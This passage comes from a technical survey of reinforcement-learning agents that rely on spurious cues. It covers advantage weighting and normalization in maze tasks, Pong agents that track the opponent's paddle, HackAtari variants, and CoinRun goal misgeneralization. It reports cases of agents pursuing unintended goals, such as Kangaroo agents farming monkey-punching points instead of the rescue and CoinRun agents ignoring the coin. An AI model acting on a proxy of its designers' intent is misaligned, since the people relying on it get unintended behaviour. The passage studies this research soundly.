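| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.043 | −0.882 | −0.608 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.055 | −0.960 | −0.456 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.051 | −0.985 | −0.321 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.044 | −0.994 | −0.235 |

In the first row the agent moves at random. The Q-value of moving left is 0.662 with the key and 0.038 without it, so the average value at location 6 is

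0.832 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.662) + 0.168 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.038) ≈ 0.695

Moving right therefore has an advantage of 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without it. The theorem also gives 0.305 for moving right with the key. The pair "has the key, moves right" makes up p = 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of the visits and the other pairs average 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305.

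If the update weights samples by Q-values, reaching the door without the key has a weight of 0 and doesn't change the policy, while every successful move right makes moving right more probable. If it uses advantages instead, the failure has more than twice the weight of the success.

But most of that −0.695 has nothing to do with moving right. Moving left without the key has almost the same advantage, −0.657, because being at location 6 without the key is bad whatever the agent does next. Only the difference of 0.038 bears on the choice between the two moves. The advantage is so negative because the value estimate already omits the key. An estimate that took the key into account would give moving right without it an advantage of just −0.019.

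A negative weight can still be useful because it makes the agent less likely to repeat the action it just took, so an agent without the key keeps trying both directions.

The lower rows show how far the reweighting can go. When the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time, moving right without the key has about 165 times the weight of moving right with it. But fewer than one visit in a thousand happens without the key, and on those visits the agent moves right only a tenth of the time. Moving right with the key is therefore at least 9,000 times as common, and its total contribution (weight times frequency) is still at least roughly 50 times as large. So the advantage reduces the imbalance in the data but doesn't come close to removing it, and I think more of its benefit comes from the small weight on the routine move than from the large weight on the rare one.

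### Why finite samples make a difference

The bottom row also shows what the small weight does. Suppose the agent has the key and moves right 90% of the time. Each sampled move changes its log-odds of moving right, before multiplying by the step size, as follows:

- Q-values: +0.1 after a move right, −0.855 after a move left
- advantages: +0.0006 after a move right, +0.0396 after a move left

Both pairs of numbers average to +0.0045 at these frequencies, as expected from the baseline proof. But if the agent visits location 6 ten times, there is a 35% chance that it never moves left. In that case, the Q-value update is +0.1 per visit, over 20 times too large, while the advantage update is smaller than average. The network uses mostly the same parameters for visits with and without the key, so an oversized update toward moving right probably affects both. A batch with no keyless visits has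 no updates to counteract this.

Chance errors of this kind would average out if the distribution of data stayed the same, but in on-policy learning, an action that has become less likely by bad luck also appears less often in the next batch. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, isolated this effect in a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared a lower and a higher baseline that gave equally noisy gradients. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, as did all 15 with the value function as baseline.

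A low baseline makes most weights positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. Updating on raw Q-values is equivalent to using a baseline of zero, which is low for any task where most returns are positive.

In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Mei, Chung and colleagues later worked out how quickly an agent can commit to one action before it risks never trying the others again. Suppose an agent keeps drawing the same mediocre action. Without a baseline, the combined probability of all the other actions can shrink exponentially, fast enough that the agent may never try them again. With the value baseline, it shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of draws, which guarantees that the agent will eventually try another action. The noise in the updates is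 unbounded in both cases, so noise reduction can't explain the difference. The proof bounds an action's advantage by 1 − π(a), the one-state analogue of Suau's factor.

Escape can take a long time. In one of their simulations, the agent started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best of 20 actions and needed about 8 million updates to escape. The guarantee applies to the *natural* policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when it samples an unlikely action, whereas Suau used ordinary REINFORCE and PPO. Both groups studied agents that stop trying an action, and Suau connects this with agents that stop using a factor.

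### PPO and REINFORCE in the three mazes

Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE on Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, using either Q-values or advantages, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. With PPO, the agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and the altered mazes, while those trained with Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. REINFORCE gave similar results even though it doesn't limit the size of an update as PPO does.

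The results also show that Key2Door's reward scheme does not explain why Q-trained agents fail. In Key2Door, failing at the door gives a reward of 0, so it contributes nothing to a Q-weighted update. But Q-trained agents also failed in the T-Maze and Diversion, where the wrong ending gives a reward of −1 and therefore does contribute to the update.

To see whether the agents used the key, Suau compared each policy's action probabilities with and without it at six locations, using the KL divergence as before. The Q-trained policies could come to disregard the key, and the advantage-trained ones relied on it more. The contrast was sharper in the other two mazes:

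- **Frozen T-Maze:** after 100,000 steps, the Q-trained agent largely ignored the signal everywhere except at the start. The advantage-trained agent used it throughout the maze.
- **Diversion:** the Q-trained agent had learned to ignore the row digit after 10,000 steps, while the advantage-trained agent kept using it.

The T-Maze agents also differed in their routes. Several routes to each goal are equally short. The Q-trained agent settled on one for each colour, while the advantage-trained agent kept using a variety of them and so still needed the signal. The advantage-trained agent may have succeeded because advantages directly preserved its use of the signal, or because they kept its routes varied enough that it always needed the signal. The second explanation seems to me at least as likely.

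Larger batches helped the Q-trained agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. If the problem is that batches lack the informative cases, a larger batch should help only while the agent still produces such cases. If the agent moved at random, 32 independent visits to location 6 would almost certainly include at least one without the key. If it took the best action 70% of the time, the chance that it had the key on all 32 visits would be 56%, and at 90% the chance would be about 97% or higher. A T-Maze agent that has stopped crossing between the paths no longer produces the informative cases, so enlarging the batch cannot add them.

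Suau cautions that using advantages doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the true causes of reward, and he draws no conclusions about complex tasks from three toy mazes.

### Does normalization remove the scaling?

Suau blames *advantage normalization* for PPO's failures in his and his colleagues' earlier experiments, where the agents also used advantages. PPO splits each batch of experience into minibatches. By default, Stable-Baselines3, the library he used, subtracts the minibatch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). PPO coped with the altered Key2Door when he turned normalization off, but failed when it was on. He concludes that normalization removes the scaling effect of the advantage.

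Dividing every weight in a minibatch by the same number doesn't change their ratios. Subtracting the mean does, but it is only another baseline and mostly affects the smallest weights. *SeeUPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for language agents, includes a proof that batch-wide normalization doesn't change which policy is optimal for its update, because the same two constants apply to every sample.

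However, the constants differ from one minibatch to the next. For example, two hypothetical minibatches each have 32 visits to location 6 and use the advantages in the bottom row of Suau's table. In minibatch A, the agent always has the key and moves right 29 times and left 3 times. Minibatch B is the same, except that the agent makes one of the moves right without the key.

| Sampled move | Raw advantage | Normalized in A | Normalized in B |
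|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with key | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Left, with key | −0.044 | −3.06 | −0.08 |
| Right, no key | −0.994 | (none) | −5.46 |

Normalization preserves the scaling within minibatch B, where the keyless move still has by far the largest weight. But it multiplies the routine weights in A by more than 50 and the informative weight in B by only about 5.5. Late in training, nearly every minibatch resembles A. The agent then makes many full-sized updates from samples that should barely have changed its policy, and the rare informative update is no larger than the rest. This weakening of the scaling between minibatches and over the course of training would produce the failure Suau observed.

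Another possible cause is the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for staying random. Suau gave it a coefficient of 0.01, and Stable-Baselines3 adds it after normalizing the advantages. With raw advantages, the gap between right and left in the bottom row is 0.05. The bonus balances that gap when the log-odds of moving right reach 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the agent would still move left 0.7% of the time. After the normalization in A, the gap is 3.4 and the bonus balances it at log-odds of about 340, so the agent would practically never move left.

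As with added noise, an occasional wrong move would have little effect in Key2Door, but the bonus could matter much more in the T-Maze. When two routes are equally good, their true advantages are equal, so even a small bonus can keep the agent using both, unless normalization magnifies chance differences between their estimated advantages.

Related problems appear in research that isn't about policy confounding. *Muesli* (2021), which describes an agent for Atari games, notes that normalized advantages stay large even when the policy is close to optimal, and relies on a falling learning rate to make training settle. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, make the same criticism and add that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative, which discourages an action that was better than average. They trained a language model on 1,460 maths problems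 that it could already solve. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved the score on a separate maths exam. The gain was modest on a set of about 40,000 problems, which they attribute to training that hadn't yet converged. This fits the idea that normalization does harm late in training, when the true advantages have become small.

Other studies of normalization report mixed results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) treats normalization as a step size that changes during training, and found that it helped on some simulated robot tasks and hurt on others. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) cites a large comparison in which it made little difference. These results concern ordinary performance, which in the mazes did not show whether the agent had dropped a factor.

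*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020), a study of robot navigation, comes closest to testing the mechanism. It found normalization harmful and tried two repairs, never dividing by less than 1 and replacing each minibatch's statistics with a running average. Training still became unstable later, so neither small divisors nor noisy statistics fully explained the harm. The same repairs would be worth trying in Key2Door, where a run takes less than five minutes on a laptop. If PPO recovered when every minibatch had the same divisor, the likely cause would be uneven scaling between minibatches. If it recovered only with a larger entropy bonus, the likely cause would be the loss of exploration.

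## Atari agents that track the wrong object

In the Atari game Pong, the program that controls the opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can play well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. This misleading correlation holds however the agent plays, unlike the one in the mazes, which agents created themselves by settling into a route. Researchers had used Pong as a test for about a decade before a team reported that trained agents were watching the opponent's paddle.

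### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simplified game of table tennis. Each player has a paddle that moves up and down, and wins a point when the other player misses the ball. The agent's reward is 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. A game ends when one player has 21 points, so the agent's total reward for a game ranges from −21 to 21.

In Pong, the opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent make random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 99.6%.

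A rough calculation shows how useful the paddle is as a guide. Paddles in Pong have about 156 pixels of vertical travel. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a similar range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Someone who predicts the ball's height from the opponent's paddle would then typically be wrong by

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that ignores the ball can still block it most of the time.

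The game contains these dependences:

- ball's height → height of the opponent's paddle
- ball's height, height of the agent's paddle → whether the agent returns the ball
- ball's height, height of the opponent's paddle → whether the opponent returns the ball

In Pong, the opponent's paddle is a relevant variable, unlike the kettle's lamp, because the agent wins points only when the opponent misses. A strong player would look at the paddle to decide where to aim. The agent's mistake is to track the ball by the paddle's height instead of the ball's own, which makes Pong mainly a case of false omission.

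In Pong, the opponent's position correlates almost perfectly with the ball's even when the agent moves at random, so this is not a case of policy confounding. Remedies such as random actions and large replay buffers worked in the mazes by supplying cases where the correlation fails, but ordinary Pong contains very few such cases. Delfosse and colleagues trained on a version of the game that repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. This stops agents from memorising a sequence of moves, but it doesn't stop the opponent from following the ball.

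They also suggest that agents might prefer the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why agents trained with different algorithms make the same mistake.

### How SCoBots exposed the reliance on the paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found the problem using Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots). A *concept bottleneck* forces a model to describe its input in terms people understand before it makes a decision. Earlier such models mostly classified images and used properties of single objects, such as colour. SCoBots also use relations between objects, which are usually needed to play games.

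A SCoBot turns frames into actions in these steps:

1. An extractor lists the objects in recent frames with their properties, including type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. A set of hand-written functions computes relations from these properties. Examples are the vertical distance between two objects and the velocity of one.
3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from the resulting numbers.
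4. After training, an algorithm called VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, which chooses an action by comparing one number at a time with a threshold.

In the game Skiing, the decision tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Anyone can follow the branches that led to a decision and see which numbers it depended on.

The tree-based agents depend more on the relations than the network-based agents do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents' scores fell in six of nine games, while the network-based agents' scores fell noticeably in only one. A network can subtract one height from another by itself, but a tree has to approximate the subtraction with many separate thresholds.

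The extractor reads object positions from the console's memory, so SCoBots start with an almost perfect description of the scene. Agents that must learn object slots from pixels face a harder problem. To imitate a worse extractor, the experimenters hid objects 5% of the time and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to their positions. The network-based agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

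In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This surprised Delfosse and colleagues, who then looked more closely at the opponent's movements and discovered the correlation.

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, had not revealed this problem. For PPO and DQN agents playing Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would assume that the agents watched the ball and aimed past the opponent.

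Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may not be faithful to the agent's reasoning. A map that marks the opponent's paddle as important is still correct, because the agent does depend on the paddle, but the map doesn't show whether the agent uses it to aim or to locate the ball. The tree does show this, because it includes the relation that the agent compares with a threshold.

A tree is limited evidence too, because it only approximates the trained network and a single path through it explains only one decision. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also modified the game.

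### Hiding the opponent and removing it from the input

They tested the trained agents, without further training, in two altered versions of Pong. In *NoEnemy*, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In *LazyEnemy*, the opponent is visible but stops moving after returning the ball, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is as the ball approaches the agent.

They then trained new SCoBots that could not use the opponent's paddle. This is called *concept pruning*, in which a person deletes concepts that the agent should not need. The paper discusses deleting only the distance between the two paddles, but for the experiment the team removed the opponent from the list of objects. Deleting only the distance might well have failed, because the network could have recalculated it from the heights of the two paddles.

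All the agents trained for 20 million frames, with three random seeds per type.

| Agent | Score in original Pong | Result in NoEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on pixels | 16.4 | about the level of random play |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | about the level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | still able to play |
| Random moves | −20.7 | not applicable |

The scores in the original game are practically the same, given that they varied by between 1.5 and 1.9 points, so nobody could have used them to predict which agent would fail when the opponent disappeared. Several DQN agents also failed in NoEnemy, so using a replay buffer did not prevent the failure here.

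The pruned SCoBot never receives the opponent's position, so making the opponent invisible in NoEnemy changes nothing in its input, and it should play exactly as it did before. Its success there is therefore less informative than its score of 17.5 in the original game, which shows that an agent can learn to play well from only the ball and its own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agent wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

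Pruning also has a drawback, because an agent without information about the opponent can't aim away from it. This doesn't lower the score in Pong, but it could against an opponent that handled steep shots better. Pruning also requires someone to know which object is misleading. The tree helped to find it here, but Pong has only three moving objects and simple rules.

Another approach left the opponent in place and changed the reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. They did this mainly to speed up learning, since an agent that moves at random gets a reward only about once in 2,230 steps. The extra reward made winning shots about 2.7 times as frequent early in training. They also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, possibly because a reward at every step penalises even a 4-pixel error, while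 the ordinary reward stays the same as long as the paddle hits the ball.

### Simplified versions of 17 Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built a collection of altered Atari games called HackAtari to test whether Pong is a special case. They have no access to the games' source code, so they change values in the console's memory while a game is running. For example, they make the Pong opponent lazy by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value whenever the ball's horizontal speed shows that it is moving towards the agent.

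HackAtari contains more than 224 variants of over 33 games. The study used 17 games and 32 variants, though one passage of the paper gives the number of variants as 30. Most of the variants are meant to be easier than the original or equally hard. Some change only colours, while others change how the game behaves. The agents trained on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, and then played the variants without further training.

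The table shows the scores before and after five of the changes. IMPALA is an algorithm that collects experience on many machines at once. The agent with object masks receives an image in which only the objects remain.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with object masks | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 18 → 12 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
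| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 94 → 80 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 688 → 469 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The DQN agent never got across when the cars were stopped, even though stopping them makes the task trivial for a person.

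Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score across the full set of variants. SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20% on a scale from random play to expert human play. IMPALA stayed above the human level on average, although it lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games compared with humans.

Object-centric agents handled colour changes well. When the boxer turned red, PPO on pixels went from winning almost every exchange to losing narrowly, while an agent that saw the objects as plain binary masks scored 96 in both versions. Object-centric agents had more trouble with gameplay changes, as the Freeway result shows, and even SCoBots kept their losses below 30% in only 9 of the 15 games. Describing a scene as objects removes false cues in pixel colours, but an agent can still rely on an object that is a false cue.

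In the Pong row, PPO on pixels lost 85% of its advantage over random play, which scores about −20.6, when the opponent froze. IMPALA lost only 10% and the agent with object masks 16%, although both had trained against the same opponent and could see its paddle throughout. The correlation evidently allows an agent to rely on the paddle but doesn't force it to. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training procedure may have helped it in general, but they didn't vary the parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered.

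The ranking warrants caution because the agents came from different sources, and those with object masks trained for only 40 million frames. SCoBots also let people remove misleading concepts by hand, and if the tested ones had been pruned this way, some of their robustness came from the people who pruned them.

### Does a lower score show that the agent used a false cue?

An agent might fail in a variant simply because it has never seen a similar one. The same doubt arose with the simulated robots that fell over in unfamiliar postures. This is a serious alternative explanation in Boxing, where an agent that has always controlled a boxer of one colour may not recognise a red one. That would be a failure of perception and needn't involve a false belief about what earns reward.

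Blüml and colleagues respond that their variants simplify the games. Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions, where a lower score might just reflect the added difficulty. They argue that if an agent still fails when the task is easier, it never learned to choose its actions for the right reasons.

To check that the variants were easier, the researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of the 128 who took part properly. Each person was assigned one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variant for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the variant adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The researchers define a simplification as a variant in which people at least maintain their scores, so these two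 are doubtful cases.

The human results are good evidence against difficulty as an explanation, but they have several weaknesses:

- The players always met the variant last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice.
- They could also learn during the 15 minutes they spent on the variant, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed.
- A sample instruction page tells the player that all cars have stopped. The consent form describes the changes as unknown, so it isn't clear how much the players were told.
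- In Pong, they were beginners who lost badly in both versions, and the uncertainty ranges for their two scores overlap widely.

An easier task can still be unfamiliar. People know from experience outside the game that a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one. An agent that has only seen moving cars has no basis for concluding this, so its failure to do so doesn't prove that it relied on a false cue. The comparison shows that agents generalize worse than people do, which matters in itself, but it doesn't explain why in any particular game.

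Kangaroo illustrates another problem, a reward that does not match what the game's designers wanted the player to do. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, and she also earns points by punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor yields more reward than the rescue, and agents tend to learn to stay there and punch. If such an agent scores nothing in the HackAtari variant that removes the monkeys, it may still have attributed its training reward correctly.

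The case for a false cue is strongest in Pong because the cue appeared in the SCoBot's tree, hiding it ruined the agent's play, and an agent trained without it played just as well. The colour tests add some support by showing that object-centric agents are fairly insensitive to appearance. When such an agent fails after a change of gameplay, unfamiliar pixels are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

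The evidence is less complete for agents that work directly on pixels. A drop in score alone can't distinguish an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball from one that is merely confused by an unusual scene. A more direct test would be to place the opponent's paddle at a chosen wrong height while the ball approaches. An agent that relies on the paddle should move to that height, while a confused agent should miss in no particular direction.

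### Is following the paddle a mistake?

The training reward depends only on points. If the agent wins as many points by watching the opponent as by watching the ball, it has done what its designers asked, and they have no grounds for calling the result an error. Watching the opponent is arguably even the better policy if the flickering ball is hard to see.

The scores support part of this argument. The SCoBot that used the paddle scored 17.2 points and the one that couldn't scored 17.5, so the training reward gave no strong reason to prefer either policy. But the scores don't show that relying on the paddle is optimal, because both agents fell short of 21, and PPO reached 20.9 in an older version of the game that doesn't repeat actions at random.

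As with the kettle's lamp, relying on the opponent's paddle becomes a mistake only when conditions change, for instance if the designers want the agent to play Pong against other opponents. A human opponent doesn't always keep level with the ball, so the agent would lose its only information about where the ball is.

The objection does hold against the way researchers describe the problem. Delfosse and colleagues speak of a *misaligned* agent that pursues a side-goal. But an agent that follows the paddle in order to return the ball may have the same goal as one that follows the ball, and a worse way of locating it. The difference matters because a designer would correct a wrong goal by changing the reward, and a bad source of information by changing the input or the training games.

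Changing the training games would be the most direct solution. If the opponent froze in some of them, an agent that relied on the opponent's paddle would lose points, and the ordinary reward would favour tracking the ball. But someone has to identify the misleading cue before knowing which games to add. Blüml and colleagues also warn that agents may overfit to HackAtari's particular changes as the collection becomes popular.

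### COMET and causal models of the game

An automatic remedy would have to distinguish the ball from the paddle without a person pointing out the difference. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, try to do this by reconstructing the rules of the game. Their program, COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), produces a world model made of readable equations. It works as follows:

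1. Record a game, including both the frames and the contents of the console's memory.
2. Detect the objects in each frame.
3. Find the memory cells that determine each object's properties. COMET uses symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. It might find that the ball's height equals a certain cell minus 14.
4. Search for the rule that updates each of these cells. If the rule involves another cell, such as the ball's vertical speed, add that cell to the list and find its rule too.
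5. When no cells are left, ask a language model to label each one with its meaning.

Dillies and colleagues tested COMET on Pong and Freeway, using one game of about 8,000 steps played by a person. COMET found the correct memory cells for the positions of the objects and the speed of the ball, but it inferred the wrong rule for the opponent in Pong. The opponent's paddle moves towards the ball, which requires comparing their heights. COMET instead inferred that the ball's vertical speed determines the paddle's movement. This rule is simpler and fits most of the recorded steps, since a paddle that keeps up with the ball usually moves at the same speed.

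The program was designed to prevent agents from being misled by the opponent's paddle, but it made the same mistake. It made a similar error in Freeway, where its rules for the cars included a cell that stays at −1 throughout the game. When the researchers changed that cell by hand, the cars kept moving at the same speed.

They made such changes only to check the finished model, but propose building them into COMET. In Pong, COMET would change the ball's speed and check whether this directly changes how the opponent moves. A change in speed soon changes the ball's height, and the opponent then reacts to the height. To separate the two rules, COMET would have to hold the height fixed while changing the speed, or look only at the next step. An alternative proposal is to let a language model choose the more plausible rule, which would replace human knowledge of the game with the model's.

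COMET also needs access to the internal state of the environment. Dillies and colleagues point out that most agents train at least partly in simulators, where such access is often possible. A robot in a real kitchen would not have this access.

They also did not train any agents with the models, so it remains open whether a correct one would help. An accurate model of Pong would include an opponent that follows the ball, so an agent that practised inside it would see the same correlation as in the real game and could learn the same bad habit. The model would be useful if the agent planned with it, though, because the equations show that the ball bounces off the agent's paddle only where the two meet. It would also let a training program generate games in which the opponent behaves differently.

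### Relative positions

Most object-centric agents receive the position of each object as coordinates on the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replace these with positions relative to one chosen object, the *anchor*:

relative position = position of the object − position of the anchor

The agent represents each object's position and velocity relative to an anchor, which in most Atari games is the object the player controls. A pot five pixels to the right of the player then has the same relative position wherever the two are on the screen, so the agent doesn't have to learn separately what to do in each place.

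The method addresses one kind of spurious attribution. If rewards depend only on where objects are relative to each other, the absolute position of the scene is irrelevant, and an agent with relative inputs can't learn to rely on it, although fixed objects such as walls still reveal where the anchor is. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the entire scene at test time, the agent lost 50% of its score with absolute coordinates and about 1% with relative coordinates.

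The agents trained on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five seeds each, and were then tested on HackAtari variants. The transformer network accepts any number of objects in any order, while the simple network takes a fixed-length list. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

| Network | Coordinates | Score in the original games | Drop in HackAtari variants |
|---|---|---|---|
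| Transformer | absolute | 0.54 | 30% |
| Transformer | relative | 1.10 | 4% |
| Simple network | absolute | 0.62 | 62% |
| Simple network | relative | 0.77 | 7% |
| PPO on pixels | none | 0.69 | 7% |

Relative coordinates clearly helped both networks. But ordinary PPO on pixels, in the bottom row, also lost only 7%, whereas pixel-based agents had collapsed in many HackAtari variants in the study by Blüml and colleagues. The two studies used different sets of games and measured the drop differently, so SCoBots' 20% and the 4% here aren't comparable. The new figures show that relative coordinates repair a weakness of agents with absolute coordinates, but not that they make agents much more robust than those that see pixels.

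In Pong, relative coordinates may even make the false cue easier to use. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100, and the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at 120. With its own paddle as the anchor, the agent receives 20 for both the ball and the opponent. It can use either value to move the correct 20 pixels, and since the two almost always agree in training, it has no more reason to use one than the other. If the opponent then freezes at 60, the values become 20 for the ball and −40 for the opponent, and an agent that relies on the opponent moves the wrong way.

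The second number is the vertical distance between the paddles, which the SCoBot's tree had also used. Derstroff and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method preserves this kind of information. The agent can still get the distance between any two objects by subtracting their relative positions, so it keeps everything it might need. But the method removes only the absolute position of the scene, so any other information that might mislead the agent remains.

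The method also depends on human judgement in choosing the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues tested different anchors in Tag, a game where the agent has to catch a target among other moving objects. The transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target. With a distractor as anchor, it made 0.7, fewer than the 1.8 it made with absolute coordinates.

With the player as anchor, the agent maintained its performance when the number of distractors rose from 5 in training to 10 in testing, so it had learned to ignore objects unrelated to the reward. However, the distractors in Tag are easier to ignore than the paddle in Pong because their positions don't reveal where the target is.

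## Cues that predict success only in the training tasks

The misleading correlation in Pong was already part of the game, but researchers have also deliberately built such correlations into training tasks. They add a cue that accompanies success during training, then remove or reverse it for the test, so they know in advance which variable is misleading. More exploration doesn't help if the correlation holds in every training task, which was also true in Pong but not in the mazes.

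### CartPole with eight extra inputs

In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to a maximum of 500. The four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of causal methods, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added eight inputs that encode the best action during training but become random noise at test time.

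They compared ordinary PPO, which receives all 12 inputs, with a version called CausalPPO, which receives only the original four.

| CartPole version | PPO, training | PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Pole twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

Ordinary PPO loses more than 94% of its score in every version and drops the pole about as quickly as an agent that moves at random. An analysis of its inputs showed that it still used the real variables along with the extra ones.

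The size of the extra inputs may have made the problem worse. The experimenters set the strength of the cue to 5.0, while the pole's angle stays below about 0.21 radians until the episode ends. If the strength is the size of the signal, the cue is more than 20 times as large as the angle. In the two-feature example, gradient descent gave most of the credit to the irrelevant feature because it was larger.

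According to the survey, CausalPPO removes 99.8% to 100% of the gap between training and test scores. But its designers chose by hand the eight variables it ignores, so it does not discover which variables matter. Without those variables, it is ordinary PPO playing ordinary CartPole. The noise never reaches it, so its training and test scores were bound to agree. The experiment measures the damage a misleading cue can do, but does not show how an agent could identify the cue without help.

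### CoinRun

The best-known case of this kind comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program can generate an almost unlimited number of different levels, but the coin is always at the end.

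In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places after training. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal.

An agent that runs to the end often hits the coin by accident, so it can score fairly well without seeking the coin. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found that such accidents happened 55.50% of the time and that a standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often. The paper's own agent got the coin 71.70% of the time after collecting images from 50 test levels without any reward.

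Changing the training levels is simpler if someone knows what to change. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tested a case in which position did not predict reward. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the training reward equally well, so whether this choice is an error depends on which of the two the designers intended.

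### Representations that keep too much or too little

Colour is also the misleading cue in an experiment by Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They divide an agent's network into an encoder, which turns the image into a state representation, and a decision part, which chooses an action from that representation. To find out which part is responsible for a failure, they measure three returns in the test environment:

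- A, the return of the agent as trained
- B, its return after retraining only the decision part in the test environment
- C, its return after retraining both parts there

The agent's total shortfall, or *regret*, is C − A. Its *decision regret*, B − A, is what it could have gained by using its existing representation better. Its *recognition regret*, C − B, is what it could have gained only by changing the representation.

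If most of the regret is decision regret, the representation is *over-specific*, meaning it contains what the task requires but also irrelevant details that interfere with the decision part. If most of it is recognition regret, the representation is *under-specific*, meaning it lacks something the task requires. These two problems correspond closely to false reliance and false omission, so measuring the two kinds of regret offers a way to tell them apart without inspecting the network.

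In the experiment, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze. The door can be in the north, centre or south of a wall. During training, the key and door are red for the north position, green for the centre and blue for the south, so the agent could memorise one route per colour. In the test, they are always grey. Hüyük and colleagues trained one agent on the unaltered images, another on images with all keys and doors coloured grey, and a third on images with false doors that hid the real door's position. The maximum regret is 1.

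| What the agent sees | Training regret | Test regret | Decision regret | Recognition regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.647 | 0.264 |
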